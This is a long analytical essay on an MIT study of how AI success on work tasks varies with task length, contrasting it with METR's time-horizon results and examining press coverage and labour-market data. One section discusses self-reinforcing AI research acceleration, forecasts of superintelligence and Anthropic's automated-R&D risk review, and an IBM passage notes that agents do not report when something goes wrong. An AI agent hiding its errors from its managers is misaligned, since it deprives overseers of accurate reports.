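Pooling is no better an explanation. It could flatten the MIT curve if individual models or fields had steep curves that dropped in different places, as seems to happen in METR's data. The separate curves for each model are evidence against this, as are those for each job family, none of which comes close to −1. Mertens and colleagues also think errors in the graders' time estimates are unlikely to explain the gap, though they can't rule out that these errors flattened the curve somewhat.

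The remaining explanation is the kind of task, which the researchers regard as potentially more important. METR's tasks are relatively deterministic (a bug is either fixed or not), while the survey's tasks are often open-ended and draw on a wider mix of skills. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, so the case for it rests mainly on the failure of the others.

In the July version of the MIT study, computer and mathematical occupations have a slope of −0.29 (standard error 0.06, based on 5,755 grades), almost the same as the survey's average. If METR's curve were steep because of its subject matter, the curve for these occupations should be steep too. The steepness is more likely to come from what the models had to produce and how someone checked it.

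METR's definition of a long task probably matters here. Each task has to be a unit of work that can't be trivially split up. METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems therefore counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only makes sense in light of earlier attempts. The MIT survey has no such rule, so a hotel roster can count as a long task simply because it has many shifts to fill. METR's rule therefore favours tasks in which an early mistake ruins later work, and success on such tasks should fall steeply with length.

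The two studies also require different kinds of answers. A METR agent given an eight-hour programming task has to deliver a working program, and automatic tests will expose mistakes in the parts they cover. The survey's models had no tools and only had to write a text of up to 700 words. Writing a 700-word account of a week's work may be easier than doing the work.

Human graders can be stricter than automatic tests. METR reports that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, since code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. Stricter grading lowers the curve, but it could make the slope steeper or flatter, depending on whether reviewers find more faults in long pieces of work than in short ones.

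Length also leaves much of the difficulty unexplained in METR's own data. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This breakdown is more useful to an employer than a 50% success rate, because it implies that trying a model several times on a task will often show whether the model can do it. The survey's published success rates do not show whether office tasks divide in the same way.

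### Whether the study overturns METR's view

The announcement says that workers could be blindsided if METR's pattern held "across the economy". MIT FutureTech supplied that condition, which METR had cautioned against assuming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) called the restriction to software and research an important limitation of the original work and looked at other areas, including self-driving and the use of computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also explains on its website why even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs.

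Kwa and colleagues had also examined how closely their tasks resembled ordinary work by checking the longer ones for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Each additional feature lowered success by about eight percentage points. However, AI performance improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones, so within this limited range they found no sign that progress stalls as tasks become more realistic.

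Some forecasters have been less careful than METR about applying its trend elsewhere. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to using METR's horizons as a direct measure of real work. But it doesn't show that real work follows a rising tide, because a curve can be much lower than METR's and just as steep.

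There is also reason to expect the pace to differ between the two kinds of work. The research group Epoch AI analyzed whether AI progress has accelerated and found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. Most of the survey's tasks lack them, so a slower pace in the survey is compatible with METR's findings.

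METR has itself begun to test work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its November update, and its staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, where models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is noticeable progress, but two verbal grades cannot show whether it was sudden or gradual. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

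"Overturns" is therefore too strong. The survey gives good reason not to apply METR's steep curve to written answers in office work, a valuable correction because many forecasts rely on METR's trend. But it doesn't refute METR's finding about agents that carry out long software tasks, and MIT's re-estimate of METR's data confirmed that their success falls steeply as tasks get longer. MIT is more measured in the paper's discussion than in the headline, writing that METR's evidence aligns more closely with a crashing wave, while the survey supports a rising tide "across most job domains".

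Many jobs contain both kinds of work, which makes the findings harder to apply. A software engineer may write a project plan in the morning and spend the rest of the week finding a fault in a payment system. The survey is the better guide to how well AI would write the plan, while METR's results are the better guide to how well it would find the fault. Neither study shows how steeply success falls with task length for work in other fields that is as sequential as debugging, such as reconciling a company's accounts. METR's follow-up covered several domains, but Mertens and colleagues point out that it did not report this slope for each one.

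## IBM's reading: steady, visible change that leaves time to adapt

Much of the business coverage omitted MIT's dispute with METR and focused on what a rising tide would look like inside a company. In April 2026, IBM's online magazine, IBM Think, published *AI's advance is steady, not sudden, study finds*, which the blog asapdba reposted on 7 April. The article describes AI as spreading steadily through the workplace, in a way that workers and businesses can follow as it happens.

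IBM Think went no further than saying the change would be visible, but other outlets said workers would have time to adapt. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) described a tide that gives workers "more time to adapt". It added that even a slightly longer horizon could make a huge difference to how many workers get the chance to retrain, a passage that Briefly's *New MIT jobs report* quotes. Startup Fortune's *MIT Research* (2026), which drew on ZDNET, concluded that the "panic selling of career plans can probably stop". The MIT researchers also expect a window of several years, but the coverage gave too little support for the inference that visible change leaves time to adapt.

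### What Sebin adds to the survey

IBM Think interviewed Ayhan Sebin, head of product incubation at IBM's Software Innovation Lab, who took no part in the research. Sebin said the idea of crashing waves had always been "less accurate in enterprise settings", where improvement "quietly raises the floor across everything at once".

The survey supports the claim that improvement is broad. Frontier models improved on both short and long tasks, and success rates were fairly similar across the large job families. But the study covered only written answers to self-contained questions, which is narrower than "everything," and it included no observations of companies using AI. Sebin's comments about enterprise settings drew on IBM's experience, and the article gives no figures from it.

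Two of Sebin's other claims rest on that experience alone. One is that people without a programming background now build their own software. Sebin said that they, like developers, are becoming "10x builders", and called this "itself a rising tide dynamic". An accountant, for instance, might automate a monthly reconciliation without waiting for the IT department. The survey can't confirm this, because it tested models without tools and didn't ask them for working software. IBM's own research suggests that these builders are still a minority. *Only 25% of workers are using AI*, based on a survey of more than 2,000 chief executives, reports that a quarter of workers use AI regularly in their jobs, although 86% of the executives think their people are ready for it.

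The other claim is that experts are becoming "agent managers", who direct AI agents, review their output and confirm that it meets quality and legal requirements. IBM's *When the AI agent joins the org chart* gives an example from the company's human resources department, where agents match CVs to job descriptions and draw up shortlists. It also warns that agents don't report when something goes wrong, so the manager has to find the mistakes. The survey suggests that someone must review AI's work, since about a third of frontier models' answers to tasks of a few hours still fell short in late 2025. But it did not examine how well people review that work or whether their jobs are shifting toward doing so. Digital Watch's *MIT study finds steady AI growth reshapes work* includes the shift toward oversight in its summary of the study without clearly separating it from the findings.

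Sebin also expects that "only the best of the best AI native experts" will be able to manage several agents well, a less comforting prediction than the rest of the article. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, goes further in the company's *What AI means for the future of work*. He expects nearly every knowledge-based job to split in two, with high demand for people who master AI and a shrinking market for everyone else. If so, extra time will help some workers much more than others, because most people can't become top experts however long they have.

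IBM's hiring plans are more encouraging. The company is redesigning junior jobs around judgement, customer contact and oversight of automated systems, according to *IBM to triple US entry-level hiring amid AI shift* (Salivio, 2026). IBM evidently thinks newcomers can do at least some of that oversight.

IBM has several connections to the subject. It sells AI to businesses, including a coding assistant called Project Bob. *Beyond code* (Nicoud and Brodsky, 2025) describes the assistant and an alliance that brings Anthropic's Claude to IBM's customers. Mertens and colleagues included two of IBM's Granite models among the 41 they tested, although neither is in the frontier group used to estimate the time trend. Martin Fleming, a co-author of the paper, is a former chief economist and chief analytics officer of IBM (MIT IDE, *Martin Fleming*). The article mentions neither the Granite models nor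 Fleming. These connections are unlikely to have influenced the grades, since the graders did not know which model had written an answer.

### How closely the article follows the paper

The article quotes the paper three times, and in asapdba's copy two of the quotations differ from the original. One is the abstract's sentence about finding little evidence of crashing waves, which in the paper includes a parenthetical contrast with METR's work. The article omits the parenthesis and doesn't mention METR elsewhere, so its readers don't learn that another research group has evidence of steep curves in software work.

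The second change is to the authors' warning. The article quotes it as "our findings do not imply" that AI capabilities are growing slowly or that workers will be insulated from the effects. In the paper, the subject of that sentence is "the flat success–duration gradient", a narrower point about the shape of the curve, not the pace of progress. The altered quotation understates the paper's findings, which as a whole do show rapid growth.

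The third quotation, that models do a minimally sufficient job on "roughly half to three-quarters of potential tasks", is accurate. It matches the spread between job families in the April data.

IBM Think deserves credit for keeping and closing with the warning that gradual progress doesn't mean a limited impact and that improvements are accumulating quickly. Mertens and colleagues write cautiously that workers are likely to have "some visibility" into the changes and that gradual progress "may" give them more time to adjust. ZDNET leaves out the "may".

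### Whether a particular worker would see it coming

AI's average success rate can rise smoothly even if its performance on each task changes suddenly. Suppose that AI goes from always failing to always succeeding, but on a different date for each task. If one task in ten switches each year, the average rises by ten percentage points a year, about the pace that Mertens and colleagues measured. The curve by task length could also be flat if short and long tasks switch at similar rates.

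The survey can't show how close this is to the truth. Each task has about ten grades at most, from models released over two years. Across thousands of tasks, that is enough data to estimate an average trend, but far too little to follow any single task over time. The paper's theoretical model doesn't settle the question either, because its random term combines differences between tasks with luck on a particular attempt.

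In this extreme case, people with more varied work would get more warning. Suppose someone has ten tasks and AI can already do six. For the average to rise from 60% to 70% in a year, each of the other four needs a one-in-four chance of becoming a task AI can do. In a typical year AI would master one more task, and the worker could see that others were likely to follow. The chance of it mastering three or four in the same year is about 5% if the tasks switch independently, and higher if they resemble one another. But someone whose whole job consists of one of those four tasks has a one-in-four chance of seeing AI master it within the year, with no earlier sign from the job itself.

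Real tasks probably don't divide so sharply into those AI always completes and those it never does. In METR's data, GPT-5 sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about a third of tasks of a given length. The success rate also leaves out some early warning, because it counts an answer that needs only minor edits as a failure. A worker who regularly corrects AI drafts could notice the corrections getting smaller well before the drafts became usable without edits.

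This is a good defence of IBM's reading, but it applies mainly to people who use AI at work. The experts Sebin describes, who spend their days reviewing what agents produce, would be among the first to notice the change, but the three quarters of workers who don't use AI regularly would have to hear about it from someone else.

### When a firm switches

Even if AI improves gradually on every task, an employer may change nothing until the AI is good enough or cheap enough, and then change a whole process at once.

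Suppose that a firm pays an employee $120 for the three hours it takes to write a market report. An AI system can write one for $2, but each faulty report that reaches a client costs the firm $600 in refunds and repairs. Checking a report properly takes as long as writing it, so the firm must either trust the AI or do without it. If the employee never makes mistakes, the firm should compare $120 with the expected cost of an AI report:

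expected cost = $2 + $600 × (1 − success rate)

The AI becomes cheaper once its success rate passes about 80%. The table starts at a 65% success rate and adds 0.411 in log-odds each year, the yearly gain from the July version of the study.

| Year | AI success rate | Expected cost of an AI report | Reports written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | $212 | None |
| 1 | 74% | $158 | None |
| 2 | 81% | $116 | All |
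| 3 | 86% | $86 | All |

The success rate never rises by more than nine points in a year, yet the employee goes from writing all the reports to writing none. If clients became more forgiving and a faulty report cost only $400, the threshold would fall to about 71% and the firm would switch a year earlier, without needing better AI.

A flat curve can bring many such switches close together. If a firm requires the same success rate for all its written work, its ten-hour tasks qualify only about nine months after its one-hour tasks on the July figures. At METR's 2025 pace, the gap would be almost two years. The doubling time exaggerates the pace of improvement, but it is the right measure of how closely these switches follow one another.

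The April data show how little can change before a switch. Until the third quarter of 2025, frontier models never reached 80% success on tasks longer than about five minutes, so a firm that required 80% would have found almost nothing to automate. If the July trend holds, they would reach 80% on 90-minute tasks around the end of 2026 and on 15-hour tasks in the second half of 2027.

Sebin's account of experts who review AI's work suggests a reply. Suppose that the employee can check a report in 45 minutes, at a cost of $30, and rewrites the ones that fail. Each report then costs:

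expected cost = $32 + $120 × (1 − success rate)

At a success rate of 65% this is $74, so the firm would start using AI straight away. The employee's time per report would drop from three hours to 1.8 hours, then shrink slowly toward 45 minutes as the AI improved. The firm wouldn't save money by dropping the checks until the success rate reached about 94%, which would take about five years at the July pace. So where checking is quick, people may well have several years of the gradual change that Sebin describes.

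That would still cause some hardship. A team of ten that kept producing the same number of reports would need only six people from the first day, and the remaining work would disappear all at once when the firm stopped checking.

Firms also differ in their wages, clients and tolerance for mistakes, so they won't all switch to AI at the same time. Adoption can therefore be gradual across an economy even if each firm switches abruptly. This is reassuring for a government that has to plan retraining and for workers who can move to an employer that switches later, but it helps less in a town with one large employer.

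Growth in AI spending has accelerated. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so their combined growth speeds up even if neither company's does. Revenue also doesn't show whether individual customers switched suddenly. Still, the figures are a reason not to infer the pace of adoption from a steady trend in capability.

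### Whether progress is still steady

"Steady" can mean that progress comes without jumps, or that it keeps the same speed. IBM Think's headline contrasts "steady" with "sudden", so there it means without jumps, but a promise of time to adapt depends on progress keeping the same speed.

The best evidence of a change in speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on test results, computing power and the company's use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The MIT time series covers almost the same period as that earlier one. If METR is right, the MIT trend describes the slower period, and neither version of the study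 includes a model from the faster one.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. For workers, the 1.4 figure may be more relevant, because their employers can buy from any developer.

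The next table shows what such an acceleration would mean if it carried over fully to the survey's tasks. It starts in October 2025 with a task on which frontier models succeed 70% of the time and multiplies the July version's yearly gain by METR's estimates.

| Pace after October 2025 | Success rate in October 2026 | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | Early 2029 |
| 1.4 times as fast | 81% | Early 2028 |
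| 1.9 times as fast | 84% | Mid-2027 |

After a year, only six points separate the fastest case from the slowest. Someone who used AI every day might not notice the difference, and the change would feel gradual in all the cases. But AI reaches 90% about a year and a half earlier in the fastest case than in the slowest, which nearly halves the time available, so a worker can watch AI improve month by month and still badly misjudge how much time is left.

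The best argument for keeping IBM's description is that the acceleration may not carry over. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. The training methods behind recent gains in coding and mathematics are also harder to apply when success is ill-defined or, as Newsroom America adds, takes a long time to confirm. The success of a leadership programme, for example, is both hard to define and slow to confirm, so the first row of the table could still be right for much of the survey's work. Testing this would require grades for models released since August 2025.

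More alarmingly, the acceleration could feed on itself. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Better models could then speed up research further, which would produce better models sooner. A single doubling of the pace would give a steeper straight line in log-odds, but this feedback would bend the line upward, making every date in the table too late.

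Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report similarly, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that research could hit bottlenecks.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the new forecast adds little independent support for an acceleration.

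About a year of faster progress is not enough to tell a one-off increase from the start of a runaway process. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, which makes the feedback harder to measure. But even a 1.4-fold speed-up, if it lasted and reached the survey's tasks, would make success rates rise faster than in the projections Mertens and colleagues called an upper bound.

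Outsiders also had little chance to see this acceleration as it happened. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, a judgement the public learned of in November.

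Workers can find out what a company's released models can do without its internal data, by trying each new one on their own tasks. But they can't learn from those trials how soon a much better model will follow, and they would need to know that to judge how much time they have to adapt.

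## Axios's reading: no mass replacement of workers

On 2 April 2026, Axios reported that AI will change how people work but is "not going to replace them en masse". It attributed this conclusion to the MIT research and said the study counters "fear-based narratives" from some AI leaders. Axios went further than IBM Think and ZDNET, which later described what the change would look like and how long workers would have to adapt.

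Graders in the study marked answers and estimated how long tasks take, but nobody counted jobs, hires or wages, so the study contains no finding about replacement. In April, Mertens and colleagues warned that their results "will not translate directly to shares of job automation". They also wrote of "potentially substantial labor-market impacts", and by July they saw a possibility of "substantial labor market disruption in the near future". Axios may still be right that mass replacement won't happen, but that claim needs evidence about what employers do.

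### What Axios, Fortune and an industry group took from the study

Axios presented the rise from 50% to 65% as growth in the share of text-based tasks AI can complete, but the figures are frontier models' success rates on tasks that take three to four hours. The mistake weakens Axios's argument, because mass replacement would be a reasonable fear if AI could already complete 65% of all text-based tasks and would handle 80–95% of them by 2029, as the article also reports.

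Some of the article's other statements don't come from the survey either. Axios says AI is weak at the coordination and decision-making parts of management, but the survey left out work that requires going back and forth with other people. The article's evidence that AI is hard to use in practice comes from news events. The consulting firm Deloitte used AI to produce an error-filled report for a Canadian province, and the payments company Klarna pulled back from AI-led customer service.

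In *Fortune*, Nick Lichtenberg drew a different lesson from the same paper. His article, which Allwork.Space republished as *'FOBO' Is Spreading At Work* (2026), is about the "fear of becoming obsolete". He wrote that this fear points in "roughly the right direction" and that the study corrects only the timeline. MIT News's record of press coverage quotes his description of AI's advance as a "slow, rising flood". His reading is closer to the paper than Axios's because it keeps the projection that AI will become good at most text-based work. He also reports the researchers' caution that high success rates don't automatically displace anyone. But the article overstates the pace, giving annual gains of 15 to 16 percentage points where the paper's April version has 8 to 11. The full 15-point rise from 50% to 65% took five quarters.

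The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, also used the study in a post on its blog, Project DISCO (Disruptive Competition Project). The post combines the study with a paper on "pro-worker AI" by the economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, and concludes that AI will probably change jobs rather than wipe them out "on a sudden, mass scale". This is a weaker claim than Axios's, because the word "sudden" leaves room for large losses spread over many years.

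The post also cites history: more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. This is good evidence that new kinds of work appear, but it covers 78 years and doesn't show whether the people who lost the old work got the new. The association's members have a commercial interest in a reassuring answer, so it matters that the post relies mainly on this history, not the survey, to support its claim that replacement won't be "mass".

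More workers seem to fear job loss from AI than expect it. Lichtenberg cites a KPMG survey in which four in ten named job loss from AI as one of their primary fears, nearly twice the share of a year earlier. Project DISCO cites a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in which 18% thought AI or automation was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their own job within five years.

### From a usable answer to a lost job

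Capability is what AI can do in a test, adoption is what organisations use it for, and employment is how many people they pay. Axios drew a conclusion about employment directly from a finding about capability, but several things can happen between the two.

The survey's scenarios supplied all the information the models needed, but in practice a firm has to gather that information and give it to the model. A hotel manager who wants AI to write a roster must find out who has asked for leave, how many rooms guests have booked and which employees can cover the front desk. If that takes two hours and writing the roster takes one, even an AI that writes perfect rosters saves the manager at most one of those three hours. AI agents that can open files and search databases reduce the work of gathering information, but the survey didn't measure by how much because its models had no tools.

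The firm also has to pay for the "last mile", the work of fitting a general AI model to a particular use. Fleming, Li and Thompson, who also co-wrote the rising-tide study, analysed this cost in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*. One of their examples is computer vision, where developers train a model on a broad set of images and then customise it for a specific job, such as inspecting products in a factory. According to insideHPC's *New Brookings Research* (2024), whether customisation is worth the cost depends on how well the system has to perform and whether suppliers can spread the cost over many customers.

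A made-up example shows why scale matters so much. Suppose a system for processing invoices costs $60,000 a year to run and maintain, and saves $6,000 worth of each clerk's time a year. Even if the AI works equally well everywhere, a company with 100 clerks would gain $540,000 a year, one with ten would break even, and one with three would lose $42,000. But if a supplier could sell one system to 20 companies with three clerks each, without customising it again, the cost would fall to $1,000 per clerk and all 20 companies would gain.

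Thompson and Damian Saccocio of MIT FutureTech centred their argument on cost in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026), which *Fortune* published in November. The essay draws on an earlier study of about 1,000 tasks that computer vision might perform. At the prices of the time, automation would have paid for itself on tasks that made up only 23% of the wages paid for that work. A factory that bakes more than 70 million loaves a year might gain from a system that checks ingredients for spoilage, but a corner bakery would never recover the cost.

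Language models are cheaper to start using, because a firm can pay for a general-purpose model by the amount of text it processes. Thompson and Saccocio argue that the main expense then becomes making the output reliable. Since the best models' answers are usable about two thirds of the time, a firm has to work out where it can trust them and pay people to review or redo the rest. Getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step. They expect firms to hand work to AI when it becomes cheaper than a person, which will happen "task by task and firm by firm".

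This argument explains better than Axios does why a capable AI might replace few people, but it doesn't show that few people will be replaced in the end. The 23% figure applies to vision systems with high fixed costs, and the essay gives no equivalent figure for language models. Costs also protect jobs only while they stay high. If AI became reliable enough for a firm to stop paying for review, as in the earlier market-report example, the same reasoning would imply rapid automation.

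Small firms may have the most protection from automation. Thompson explained in an October interview, *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), that fixed costs favour larger firms. That is limited comfort, since a large employer that automates can affect thousands of people at once.

Mertens told MIT Sloan that entire occupations won't simply disappear, because many jobs include tasks that language models can't do. But an occupation can survive and still employ far fewer people. If AI took over 40% of the hours in a job and employers could regroup the remaining tasks, they would need 40% fewer people for the same amount of work. To keep everyone employed, output would have to grow by about two thirds (1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.67). That could happen where lower prices attract many new customers. It is unlikely in work such as preparing annual accounts, because a company needs only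 one set a year, whatever the price.

### Whether AI takes the expert part of a job

The effect on pay depends on which tasks AI automates. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that people with more expertise can do all the tasks that less expert people can, but not the reverse, and that everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. If automation removes the expert tasks, more people can do the job, and pay falls as they enter it. If it removes the simple tasks, the job becomes more demanding, fewer people qualify and pay rises.

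The main example compares two clerical jobs that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. Both involved many routine tasks, so a measure of how much of each job a computer could do would have predicted similar results.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that computers took over | Mostly the simpler ones, such as basic bookkeeping | Mostly the more expert ones, such as computing prices |
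| Tasks that remained | Solving problems and making decisions that need training | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 → $18.17 | $14.30 → $12.43 |
| People employed | 1.62 million → 1.11 million | 0.54 million → 1.48 million |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while almost a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their number nearly tripled.

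The same pattern appeared across 303 occupations. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the vocabulary of official task descriptions, on the principle that descriptions of expert tasks use rarer and more specialised words. An article from MIT Sloan gives operating diagnostic imaging equipment as an example of an expert task and greeting customers as a simple one. They compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. Where simple tasks disappeared, pay tended to rise and employment to fall, while pay tended to fall and employment to rise where expert tasks disappeared. Occupations whose total number of tasks fell also tended to shrink.

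Autor and Thompson explain in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that removing simple tasks also pushes out less expert workers, which raises the average pay of those who stay. The 39% increase therefore doesn't mean that a typical accounting clerk got a 39% raise. They acknowledge that jobs may also have been lost because computers made clerks so productive that fewer were needed to meet the demand for bookkeeping.

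Either way, the example undermines Axios's closing claim that AI "isn't replacing jobs" but "gradually redefining them". Computers redefined the accounting clerk's job while the occupation lost half a million positions. The *Fortune* essay reports that navigation software lowered taxi drivers' pay and that checking software raised proofreaders' pay, but doesn't mention how many people did either job. In a blog post on the research, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) adds that the number of taxi drivers rose and the number of proofreaders fell.

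The rising-tide survey can't show which of these paths AI will put an occupation on, because it compares short tasks with long ones, and long tasks don't necessarily require expertise. Sorting a year of customer complaints by topic may take days but needs little training. Spotting a dangerous clause in a contract may take only minutes, but it needs a specialist. Comparing AI's success rates on the expert and simple tasks within each occupation would give better evidence about pay.

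### What the employment data show

Employment data up to November 2026 show no mass replacement of workers in the United States. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. But it also reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in a month when economists expected them to add more than 90,000. Unemployment can stay low despite such losses because the workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed, so the economy needs fewer new jobs. A low unemployment rate is therefore weaker evidence of healthy demand for workers than it used to be.

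White-collar employment looks worse than employment overall. In November, Axios itself reported on research by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The research found that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment, at about 31.9 million, is 1.5 million below where the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 would have put it. The researchers write that employers never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

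They also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, since the decline started two months before the release of the oldest model in the MIT survey, when few firms could have been using AI for much of their work.

Research at the Federal Reserve's regional banks also points to slower hiring. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations whose tasks are more exposed to AI, especially among young people. Workers in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they weren't leaving or losing their jobs any faster.

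Slower hiring can raise unemployment without any additional layoffs. If a constant share s of workers leave or lose their jobs each month, and a constant share f of the unemployed find one, then:

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

With s at 1.5% and f at 30%, the rate settles at 4.8%. If f falls to 25%, the rate rises to 5.7%, although no more people lose their jobs each month than before. (These shares are illustrative, not Kaymak's estimates.)

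It is harder to establish how much of the slower hiring is due to AI. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural?*, call exposure to AI an "important but not dominant" factor. The chance of finding a job fell most for people with stable work histories in highly exposed occupations. But less-exposed workers account for roughly half of the overall decline since mid-2023, and AI probably does not directly explain that half.

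Higher interest rates are the main alternative to AI as an explanation for weak entry-level hiring. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports an analysis by Iscenko and Millet, who argue that weak entry-level hiring is a predictable result. When the economy slows, firms stop hiring and fewer people quit, so newcomers have the hardest time finding work.

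The best evidence against a purely economic explanation comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms, while that of experienced workers remained stable. The researchers controlled for shocks to individual firms, which should have removed the effect if higher interest rates had led firms to cut back across the board. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting people. Still, a firm under financial pressure might cut junior programmers before junior nurses for reasons unrelated to AI, so these controls don't entirely rule out the economic explanation.

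More recent data on graduates are reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. Their unemployment did not spike compared with previous summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without a degree. The result was the same when the study counted those who wanted a job but had dropped out of the official figures.

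The two studies can both be right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at employment in exposed occupations, whereas Fairlie and Wu looked at unemployment among all recent graduates. Someone who can't get a job as a programmer and becomes a teacher counts as a loss in the first study but not in the second. Other analysts are divided. Smith (2026) concludes in the Dallas Fed's *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI has reduced demand for positions whose tasks it can do more efficiently. But an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

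Layoffs, which Axios used as its measure in April, are a poor measure of whether AI is replacing workers. The article noted that employers had cited AI in 10% of February's job cuts, and that some firms may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Layoff counts also exclude replacement through normal turnover. If a tenth of a firm's staff leave each year and AI takes over the work of half of them, the firm shrinks by 5% a year without layoffs and has 23% fewer employees after five years.

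The survey supports Axios's description of AI "advancing across the workforce" gradually rather than in sudden surges, at least in terms of what the models can do. The claim that AI won't replace workers en masse has to be tested against employment data. So far those data support it, but they leave room for a substantial effect on young people in occupations exposed to AI. They also reflect only what firms had adopted by 2026, and the projection Axios cites for 2029 is a reason not to assume the next few years will look the same.

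## Sceptical market commentary: AI falls short of the hype

Alex Krainer used the study to support doubts about the money going into AI, whereas Axios used it to reassure workers. Krainer has been a market analyst, trader and hedge fund manager since 1996, according to Trend Following Radio (2021). He publishes the daily newsletter I-System TrendCompass, which TNT Radio (2023) describes as covering more than 200 financial and commodity markets.

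In the issue of 30 April 2026, Krainer wrote that the study's results "weren't great" and that AI seemed "good enough to pass but not good enough to impress". He reported the projection for 2029 and hoped that the "massive investment" would eventually produce something better than minimally sufficient work. The free part of the issue draws no conclusion about AI shares, and only paying subscribers get the trading signals.

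Krainer gave his advice to investors in later issues. In *The AI money pit*, published on 25 May, Krainer (2026) listed the April issue among his articles on AI's flaws and asked whether the point of spending trillions was to "train up mediocre virtual employees". But he recommended profiting from the spending. An AI data centre can need up to 50,000 tons of copper, against 5,000 to 15,000 for a conventional one, so he expected years of strong demand for copper and other metals.

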